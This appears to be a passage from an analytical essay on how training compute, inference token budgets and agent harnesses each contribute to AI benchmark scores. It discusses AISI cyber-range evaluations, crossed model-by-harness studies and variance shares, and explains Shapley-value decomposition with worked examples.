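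Training uses compute once, but inference uses it on every job. Chinchilla-sized models trained with 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 290 billion and 91 billion parameters. The smaller model would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP less to train, but it would use about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP more than the larger one on each job with the token counts above. It would therefore use less compute overall until it had done about 40 million such jobs. A company with a popular product could pass that number quickly, but someone who wants only a few difficult answers never would.

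The exchange rate also depends heavily on the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger took nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, its score also rose 5.15 times as much per added token as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model's score rose more per added token.

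The larger model's advantage on SciCode is smaller when measured in compute. It uses 5.1 billion active parameters per token and the smaller model uses 3.6 billion, so a gain 5.15 times as large per token is about 3.6 times as large per FLOP. Each slope comes from only three effort settings.

Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to improve faster with extra tokens on harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference substitutes for training least effectively on hard tasks, because extra tokens help the smaller model less than the larger one there. On easier tasks, the larger model may have less left to gain. Ruiloba Portilla instead concluded that inference substitutes for training most effectively on hard, long tasks.

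### Token budgets in long cybersecurity tasks

Cybersecurity exercises suit large token budgets because an agent can test whether each step has worked. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

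As the limit rose, the total cost per success first fell and then rose. A very low limit stops most runs before they can succeed, while a very high one adds the cost of continuing runs that can no longer recover. At some point, it is cheaper to abandon a run and start a new one.

Larger token budgets also change how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the longest task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizon.

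When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens, one recent model's estimated time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so part of the measured rate of progress depends on how many tokens the tester allows. The 14-hour estimate is very uncertain because, in May, the longest task in the suite took experts 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

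AISI also runs longer exercises on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit.

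McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on the same range, including a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version levelled off near the top, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off at a low score. The other three were still improving at 100 million tokens. A plateau can therefore mean that a model has nearly finished the task or that it is stuck.

The weights still make a large difference when the token budget is the same. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, reached steps 11 and 17 on average within the 100-million-token limit. The leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the range in one of its ten attempts. If that 10% rate held, ten more attempts would have about a 65% chance of at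 least one more success.

Runs with the same token budget can also differ widely in cost. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run would therefore pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs. If each DeepSeek run had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76%, but the extra runs would not help if DeepSeek had no chance of succeeding.

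In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median solution cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. Sol's score of zero could mean either that it had reached its plateau or that it needed a larger budget.

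## What controlled comparisons of models and harnesses find

An experiment that changes only the harness measures its effect for just one model, and the same limit applies to changing only the model. To compare the two more generally, researchers use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores in one such experiment and 3% in another. Much of this difference comes from which models and harnesses the researchers picked.

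### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose three models run in two harnesses and get these average scores, which are invented:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Model B | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Harness's average | 60 | 58 | 59 |

The mean of all six scores is 59. Model A averages 68, so its model effect is +9. Harness 1 averages 60, so its harness effect is +1. If the effects simply added up, A would score 59 + 9 + 1 = 69 in harness 1. It scores 70, so this pair has an interaction of +1. Real systems also score differently each time they run, which adds a last term:

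score = mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

The noise is the difference between one run's score and the average of all runs by the same pair.

A variance share is the fraction of the total variation due to one of these terms. It equals the sum of the term's squared values across all scores, divided by the sum of the squared differences between each score and the mean. In the table, those squared differences add up to 334. The model effects contribute 324, the harness effects 6 and the interactions 4, so the shares are 97%, 2% and 1%. The parts are certain to add up to the total only if every model-harness pair has the same number of runs.

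Squaring makes the larger effect look more dominant than it is. If model effects are typically twice as large as harness effects, the model's share is four times the harness's share.

### Comparisons of finished harnesses

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. Each of the 25 model-harness pairs attempted all 107 medical tasks three times, making 8,025 runs. All five harnesses called the same copy of each model, and every run had a one-hour limit. The table gives the variance shares for each type of task.

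| | Clinical scores | Patient history | Data files | Browser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run-to-run noise | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

The harness mattered most on the patient-history tasks, where some harnesses often ended a run without an answer. On those tasks, the model accounted for 47% of the variance and the harness for 25%, so a typical model effect was only about 1.4 times as large as a typical harness effect. On the clinical-score tasks, it was 3.7 times as large. Nearly every model-harness pair scored close to zero on the data-file tasks, so the differences between pairs were mostly due to chance.

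The best harness also depended on the model. On the clinical-score tasks, Hermes led for three models, Claude Code for GPT-OSS-120B and Codex for Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B. But most of these leads were small enough that a different sample of tasks could have reversed them. The best harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type, and in both it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

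*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison using simulated office and software work, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from applicants. The later version has 274 general tasks and gives partial credit for each finished part of a task. Ten models attempted every task once in each of seven harnesses.

For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. In the runs that Yao and colleagues compared, Qwen went wrong either by picking unsuitable tools or by not producing the work after it recovered from a failed tool call.

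Stronger models were less sensitive to the harness. The rank correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across harnesses was −0.76, where −1 would mean that every stronger model had a smaller spread. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a model that fails badly in two harnesses gets both a low average and a large spread. Without Qwen, the correlation was −0.67.

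The harness still affected how often strong models fully completed a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 9.1 points between harnesses. For GLM-5.3, that share varied by 13.5 points.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether it helps to match harnesses to models. They used some tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then compared these choices with a single harness for all models on the remaining tasks. Matching raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by at most 0.14. One well-chosen harness was therefore nearly as good for average scores, even though the best harness differed between models.

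How well a model and a harness work together may also depend on the task. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, and the full study covers 52,168 runs. It measured how often a run ended normally with something to grade, whether or not the answer was right. Some pairs completed runs this way more often than the model's and harness's separate averages would predict on one benchmark, and less often on another. An interaction measured on programming tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same pair will do in customer service.

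Companies put a great deal of work into their own coding harnesses. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, compared two of these with other harnesses on its time-horizon measure. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a very simple loop, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. At each step, Triframe generates several possible actions and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest.

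METR then repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if there were no difference, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage, because people normally use them interactively. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR's wrappers for the two products were also rough, and better prompting might have helped. The test therefore gives no reason to think that METR greatly underestimates these two models by using its usual harnesses, but it does not show how much a harness designed for long unattended work could add.

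### Studies that give the harness more weight

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues argue that among leading models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. They tested three models in three versions of a harness, running each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal version had no context compression, retries or checks. The improved version added compression and retries, and the full version also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

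| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The model accounts for 3% of the variation in these scores, the harness for 88%, and the interaction, with any remaining noise, for 9%. Zhang and colleagues report the same imbalance as a ratio of 7.8, which is the average variance across harnesses for a given model divided by the average variance across models in a given harness.

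The experiment shows that a harness can matter far more than the choice among similar models. But the design made a large ratio likely, because the models were close together on a coding leaderboard and the harnesses ranged from bare to elaborate. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models and do not present the ratio of 7.8 as a general figure.

They also stress that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts, so they could easily be due to chance.

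Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, also found that the harness mattered more than the model. They used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection that usually includes runs in both a general-purpose harness and one built for the particular benchmark. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In some cases, switching from the general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

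This analysis compares scores at a given cost, so it answers a narrower question than a crossed experiment. A more capable model often costs more to run, so controlling for cost can remove part of its advantage. It can also hide the benefit of a harness that works by using more tokens.

The structure of the data also favours the harness. Most of the specialised harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so their estimated effects could fit that benchmark alone, while each model had a single estimated effect across all benchmarks.

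Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed data from the same leaderboard and could not tell whether the model or the harness mattered more. They modelled the chance of success on each task as depending on the model, the harness, the task, the benchmark and the interactions among them, without adjusting for cost. They estimated a probability of about 50% that models varied more than harnesses in their overall effect.

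The harness seemed to matter more than the model for which tasks a system solved. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that task-by-task results varied more across harnesses than across models. Systems with different harnesses can therefore have similar total scores while solving rather different tasks.

*How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses worked better with some models than with others. The size of each gain depends on how bad the alternatives are. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that examined the benchmark's leaderboard, also found large gaps between harnesses but concluded that agents still need a model with strong planning and coding ability.

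In two programming studies, the choice of harness affected scores nearly as much as the choice of model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three models, and according to *Doc2Harness* (2026), it found that scores shifted by 27.4 points with the choice of harness and 29.4 with the choice of model. The gap between harnesses also depended on the model. A harness called nanobot trailed the best one by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

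In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) reanalysed public submissions to SWE-bench. They fitted one effect for each model and one for each harness, with no interactions between the two. The harness effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9.

The fit used only 20 of the 70 possible pairs of ten harnesses and seven models. It explained 98.9% of the variation, but a close fit is easier to get when estimating 16 numbers from 20 scores. Liu and colleagues also found clear interactions between harness and model, which this kind of fit leaves out. The harness epam-ai-run beat SWE-agent by 95 of 500 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues warn that neither range measures a causal effect or a fraction of the variance. A team with a better harness may also put more effort into its submission.

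### Why the answers differ

The choice of models and harnesses can change variance shares dramatically. Suppose a poor harness joins the invented experiment from earlier, and nothing about the models or the other harnesses changes:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 | 38 |
| Model B | 60 | 58 | 32 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 26 |

The harness's share rises from 2% to 79%, and the model's falls from 97% to 21%. But model A still beats model C by 20 points in harness 1, so anyone who won't use harness 3 has no reason to think the choice of model matters less than before.

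The same thing happens with real scores. Yao and colleagues published the average for every pair on the general tasks, so readers can easily recalculate the shares after leaving some systems out. Because each pair attempted each task only once, the last column combines interaction and noise.

| Harness-Bench scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models and seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
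| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Without those two models and the Nanobot harness | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Most of the interaction between model and harness in the full set comes from a sharp drop in Qwen's scores with Goose and Nanobot, so the scores look much more consistent without Qwen. Also removing Gemma, the other weak model, leaves eight models whose averages are within five points of each other, and the model's share falls by more than half. Most of the remaining harness share comes from Nanobot, which had the lowest score with five of those eight models. Without Nanobot, the harness's share drops to 5%.

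Wang and colleagues' results also depend on which models are included. On the patient-history tasks, the ratio that was 7.8 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was 0.64 for all five models and 1.45 for the three in the main results table. The model therefore looks more important than the harness when all five models are included, but less important when only those three are, although the tasks and harnesses are the same.

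The harness appears to matter more when a study compares a wide range of harnesses, and less when it compares a wide range of models. *WildClawBench* (2026) ran 19 models in one harness, and their scores spanned 43 points, from 19.3% to 62.2%. The largest change it highlights from switching a single model's harness was 18 points. A company choosing among the few best models would be comparing a much narrower range, so the harness would matter relatively more to its decision.

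Public leaderboard data is unbalanced because teams choose which models and harnesses to combine. If strong models run mostly in good harnesses, the data can't fully separate the effects of the two, and the estimates depend on the assumptions of the analysis. A full crossed design avoids this problem by running every model in every harness, so a poor harness lowers all the models' averages.

Data on combinations of models and harnesses can be sparse. Liu and colleagues could identify a single model for only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Those 61 submissions covered 30 models and 34 harnesses, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs.

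Limits on cost and time can make a slow harness look weak. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. Switching from the Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task, and they concluded that the limit was time rather than ability. In the notation v(w, h, c), a tight limit on c lowers a slow harness's score, while setting no limit means that gains from extra compute are attributed to the harness. Either choice can increase the harness's measured effect, so a comparison should report scores at several budgets.

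Spending more does not always improve results. In *Harness-Bench*, when both harnesses ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw and earned full credit less often.

Harnesses differ most on tasks that depend on something only some of them do well. *Harness-Bench* also tested seven of the models on 26 tasks that involve images or other non-text material. Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 on these in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, compared with 65.1 and 67.3 on the general tasks. With only 26 tasks, the exact figures are uncertain, but the 44.6-point gap is too large to dismiss.

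Noise can also look like interaction. If two model-harness pairs differ by chance, the analysis counts part of that difference as evidence that one harness suits one model. Repeated runs help estimate the size of this effect. With five models, five harnesses and three runs per pair, noise alone produces an interaction share about 0.32 times the noise share, because there are 16 independent interaction terms and 50 independent differences between repeated runs (16/50 = 0.32). On Wang and colleagues' data-file tasks, noise accounts for about 13 of the 14 percentage points of interaction. Across all four task types, it accounts for about half of the average interaction share of 12%.

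Public SWE-bench scores also vary between submissions that name the same harness and model. In five cases, a team submitted the same pair more than once, and the typical difference between the highest and lowest score was 5.4 points. The top thirty submissions to the leaderboard span only 8.8 points. Three submissions of one such pair by epam-ai-run solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the harness itself had changed between submissions. A harness's name is therefore not enough to identify what a team tested.

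### Ranking models when harnesses matter

The interaction between model and harness makes models hard to rank, because a harness that helps some models more than others can reverse their order. On GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks, Gundlach and colleagues found only about a 58% chance that two models would keep the same order when both switched from one harness to another.

Hardy and colleagues measure how well a ranking would hold up with new tasks and harnesses. Their reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and, for t tasks and k harnesses, is

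reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/k + E/(tk))

M is the variance of the models' lasting differences, T is the variance of the model-task interaction, H is the variance of the model-harness interaction, and E is the remaining variance. With t tasks and k harnesses, adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(tk) but doesn't change H/k. If H equals M and the test uses two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are.

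On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems, in which a model always keeps the same harness. It was 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves, and unlimited similar tasks would have added at most 0.10. Reliability for ranking models was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with two harnesses, where unlimited tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the same formula, also adding a third harness would raise it to roughly 0.21.

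## Shapley decomposition: averaging over every order of upgrade

Someone who replaces a small model in a poor harness with a large model in a better one may want to know how much of the improvement came from each change. Variance shares can't answer this, but the scores from a crossed experiment can, as long as they include the systems that lie between the old one and the new one. Four average scores that Yao and colleagues published for the general tasks in *Harness-Bench* are enough for an example:

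| | Goose | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.5 | 73.1 |

Going from Qwen in Goose to Sol in OpenClaw raises the score by 47.2 points. If the harness changes first, it adds 32.4 points and the model then adds 14.8, so the harness looks more important. If the model changes first, it adds 45.6 points and the harness adds only 1.6.

The Shapley value averages each component's gain over the two possible orders of upgrade, which gives (45.6 + 14.8)/2 = 30.2 points for the model and (32.4 + 1.6)/2 = 17.0 points for the harness. The two values add up to the full gain of 47.2 points.

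The harness's contribution depends so much on the order of upgrades because a new harness and a new model can fix some of the same problems. Goose offers a shell and a tool for reading images, but no separate tool for reading text files. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 runs of Qwen in Goose. Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times in those runs, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. It made no such calls in OpenCode, which has a reading tool. Other models in Goose read text files through the shell instead. The bad calls occurred on only 33 tasks, so they explain only part of Qwen's low score. On some other tasks, Qwen made the key decisions but never wrote the plan it needed to carry them out.

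The two upgrades would add 45.6 + 32.4 = 78.0 points if their separate effects added up. The actual gain is 30.8 points smaller, so the interaction is −30.8. Averaging over the two orders splits the interaction equally between the upgrades, so their Shapley values are 45.6 − 15.4 = 30.2 and 32.4 − 15.4 = 17.0 points.

All of these figures include some chance variation, but a Shapley value has less than the marginal contributions it averages. If each of the four scores has independent noise with standard deviation s, the noise is about 1.4s in a single marginal contribution, s in a Shapley value and 2s in the interaction, which makes the interaction the hardest to measure.

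### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician L. S. Shapley published the general formula in 1953, as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in the set S have their new values and the others stay at the baseline. For example, if S contains only the weights, v(S) is v(w₁, h₀, c₀), where 1 marks a new value and 0 an old one. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

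φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The right bracket is the marginal contribution of i when the inputs in S already have their new values. The left bracket is the weight, which is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Those inputs can be arranged in |S|! orders, and the inputs after i can be arranged in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first and 1/3 when it comes last. When i comes second, either of the other two inputs can come first, and each case has a weight of 1/6.

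In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

It is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- The inputs' values add up to the total gain.
- Two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same value.
- An input that never changes the score gets zero.
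- If a tester adds two scores together, each input's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two scores.

Shapley's own list has only three axioms, because one of them requires both that the shares add up to the total and that an input that adds nothing gets a share of zero. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces this list.

The case of two inputs shows why the axioms allow only one division of the gain. The gain consists of what the model adds alone, what the harness adds alone, and their interaction. Additivity lets us divide these three parts separately. The harness has no effect on the model's part, so the model gets all of it, and likewise the harness gets all of its own part. The interaction appears only when both inputs change, so they play identical roles in it and must each get half. With more inputs, the same argument divides each interaction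 equally among the inputs involved.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the axioms single out the Shapley value even if they hold only for the game in question, the smaller games in which some players are left out, and the games that result from adding and subtracting these. A tester with only one table of scores therefore doesn't need to assume that the axioms hold for every imaginable game.

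Because a benchmark score is usually an average over tasks, additivity lets an analyst calculate Shapley values task by task and average them, or calculate them from the overall score, and get the same answer. On the 26 multimodal tasks in *Harness-Bench* (those with images or other non-text material), the same upgrade from Qwen in Goose to Sol in OpenClaw adds only 9.8 points, with Shapley values of 4.2 for the model and 5.6 for the harness. The values for all 300 tasks, 27.9 for the model and 16.0 for the harness, are weighted averages of the values for each group of tasks.

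Equal treatment is more debatable as a rule for giving credit. It splits an interaction equally even if one input took years to develop and the other took a weekend. The formula doesn't include cost, effort or who made what, so it can't determine who deserves credit in any wider sense.

A Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of the next change. Someone who already uses Sol in Goose should expect to gain about 1.6 points by switching to OpenClaw. The harness's Shapley value is higher, at 17.0, because it also counts the gain from making the same switch with Qwen, which this person isn't using.

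Economists met the same problem when they tried to divide income inequality among its causes, and Anthony Shorrocks adapted Shapley's method for this in work from 1999 that appeared in a journal in 2013. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain how to apply it to any outcome that depends on several inputs in a non-linear way. One of their examples is

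Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃

X₃ has no effect unless X₂ is also present. The Shapley value splits their joint term, β₃X₂X₃, equally between them, so X₃ gets ½β₃X₂X₃ and X₂ gets β₂X₂ + ½β₃X₂X₃. Inference compute can behave like X₃, because a bigger token budget does little for a model that can't reason productively for long.

The method divides only the gain over a baseline, so it doesn't attribute the constant β₀, the 25.9 points that Qwen already scored in Goose, to any of the three variables.

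### Three inputs worked in full

Suppose a team has new weights (W), a new harness (H) and a larger inference budget (C), and tests all eight combinations. These scores are invented:

| Upgraded inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| W | 30 |
| H | 15 |
| C | 12 |
| W and H | 60 |
| W and C | 45 |
| H and C | 18 |
| All three | 85 |

The team could make the three upgrades in six orders. Each row below shows how many points each input adds when its turn comes.

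| Order | Weights | Harness | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, H, C | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| W, C, H | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| H, W, C | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| H, C, W | 67 | 5 | 3 |
| C, W, H | 33 | 40 | 2 |
| C, H, W | 67 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 42 | 21 | 12 |

Every row adds up to the total gain of 75, and so do the averages. The formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For the weights, the average is 20/3 + 45/6 + 33/6 + 67/3 = 42.

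A simpler approach is to make each upgrade alone and record what it adds. That gives 20 points for the weights, 5 for the harness and 2 for compute, or 27 in total, which leaves 48 of the 75 points unexplained. Another approach is to start from the finished system and downgrade one input at a time. The score then falls by 67, 40 and 25 points, or 132 in total, which is far more than the 75 points gained from all three upgrades together.

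The interactions account for both errors. Upgrading the weights and harness together adds 50 points, 25 more than the sum of their separate effects. By the same calculation, the interaction between weights and compute is 13 points, and the one between harness and compute is 1. The separate effects and these three interactions add up to 66 of the 75 points gained, so the remaining 9 appear only when all three inputs are upgraded.

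Upgrading each input alone misses every interaction. Removing each input alone counts each two-way interaction twice, because removing either input destroys it, and the three-way interaction three times, for a total of 27 + 2 × 39 + 3 × 9 = 132. The Shapley values count each interaction once, split equally among the inputs involved. Compute, for example, gets its own 2 points, half of each of its two-way interactions (13 and 1), and a third of the three-way interaction (9), which adds up to 12.

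This kind of double counting may also be why GPT-OSS's losses in MH-Lab added up to more than its full score.

### Using fewer runs

The number of combinations doubles with each extra input. Three inputs need 8 scores, and ten harness components would need 1,024. Yao and colleagues estimate that running Sol in OpenClaw costs about 32 cents per general task, or $87 for all 274. At that price, scoring 1,024 versions of a harness once each would cost about $90,000.

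Leave-one-out removes one component at a time from the full system. It needs only n + 1 scores, or 11 in this case, and costs less than $1,000. The loss from removing a component, multiplied by 1/n, is the term in its Shapley sum for when that component is added last.

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, used leave-one-out to measure how much each language model contributes to a team. The models work together, for example by debating an answer or by passing each question to whichever model seems best suited to it. They tested 12 ways of working together on 12 datasets, using five pools of three to eight models. For the largest pool, exact Shapley values would have required 256 team scores for each method and dataset, while leave-one-out required 9. They report that the leave-one-out estimates closely tracked exact Shapley values.

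They then compared these contributions with each model's solo score. The relationship was not statistically significant in 12 of 15 groupings of model pool and type of collaboration, and the correlation was at most 0.29 in the other three. A model's solo score is therefore a poor predictor of what it adds to a team of this kind. This finding doesn't apply directly to a model's contribution in an ordinary harness, where the baseline would be a weaker model rather than a team that can work without it.

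Training can also change a model's contribution. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B inside a team with three larger models, and rewarded it for the team's answer instead of its own. This raised the team's performance by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average under each of three ways of working together. Rewarding the model only for its own answers sometimes made it better alone but made the team worse. Developers can therefore partly shape how a model interacts with the system around it through training.

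*Agent That Matters* also found that leave-one-out reliably approximates Shapley values in hierarchical teams of agents. But its accuracy depends on how the inputs interact. In the invented example above, the losses of 67, 40 and 25 give shares of 51%, 30% and 19%, close to the Shapley shares of 56%, 28% and 16%. Starting from Sol in OpenClaw, however, switching the model back to Qwen loses 14.8 points, and switching the harness back to Goose loses 1.6. Those losses add up to only 16.4 of the 47.2 points, and the model's share of them is 90%, compared with 64% under the Shapley method.

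Leave-one-out goes wrong in the *Harness-Bench* case because each upgrade partly makes up for the absence of the other. In the extreme case, a team contains two identical models and needs only one. Removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a contribution of zero. The Shapley method gives each half of what one model adds.

### The choice of baseline

Goose is an unusually bad harness for Qwen, so starting there makes the change of harness look important. The next table varies the starting harness while keeping Qwen as the starting model and Sol in OpenClaw as the final system. The last three columns use Yao and colleagues' unrounded scores.

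| Original harness | Qwen's score | Total gain | Model's Shapley value | Harness's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 25.9 | 47.2 | 30.2 | 17.0 |
| Nanobot | 34.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude Code | 61.7 | 11.4 | 12.3 | −0.9 |
| Hermes | 61.8 | 11.3 | 12.1 | −0.8 |
| Codex | 62.4 | 10.7 | 11.1 | −0.4 |
| OpenCode | 65.1 | 8.0 | 10.3 | −2.4 |

Switching from OpenCode to OpenClaw lowers Qwen's score by 6.8 points and raises Sol's by 2.1, an average change of about −2.4. So OpenClaw's value is 17.0 or −2.4 depending on which harness it replaces, even though OpenClaw and the final system are the same in both cases. The four negative values are small enough that they may well be due to chance. OpenClaw is probably about as good as those four harnesses for this pair of models, and much better than Goose or Nanobot for Qwen.

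Negative values also make percentages hard to interpret. Starting from OpenCode, the model accounts for 129% of the gain and the harness for −29%. These add up to 100%, but 129% is not a share in the usual sense, and Audoly and colleagues warn that such proportions can mislead. Giving the values in points is clearer.

The worst baseline for dividing credit is the complete absence of each input. The system needs all three inputs (weights, harness and inference compute) to score at all, so in every order the first two add nothing and the last adds the whole score. Each input comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. A strong model in a crude harness would get the same split as a weak model in an elaborate one, so the calculation gives no information about either system.

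Shapley values also depend on the floor chosen for the score. Feng and colleagues set the value of an empty team at a floor that varies by task, such as zero or the score from guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing gives 25%. With three inputs, raising the floor from 0 to 25% lowers each input's Shapley value by 25/3, or 8.3 points, which is a much larger share of a small contribution than of a large one.

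Shapley shares also depend on how the analyst chooses to divide the system into inputs. Suppose the analyst splits the harness into two inputs, tools and context management, and the system still needs every input to score at all. Each of the four inputs then gets a quarter of the credit, so the harness's combined share rises from a third to a half even though the system is unchanged.

In 1977, Guillermo Owen extended Shapley's method to players who belong to groups. The calculation first divides the gain among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. If the two harness components are in one group, the harness still gets a third of the gain and each component gets a sixth. The analyst still has to decide which components belong together, and tools that use a second model to write summaries could reasonably go in more than one group.

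### The choice of score and scale

When only full credit counts, Qwen in OpenCode completes 33.2% of the general tasks in *Harness-Bench* and Sol in OpenClaw completes 31.0%. Switching from the first pair to the second raises the average score by 8.0 points but lowers the completion rate by 2.2 points. The Shapley values for this drop are −0.7 for the model and −1.5 for the harness. The drop could easily be due to chance, but the full-credit results do not support crediting the model with a large improvement.

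The same results can also give different shares on different scales. Statisticians often convert a success rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because the second change eliminates ten of every eleven failures.

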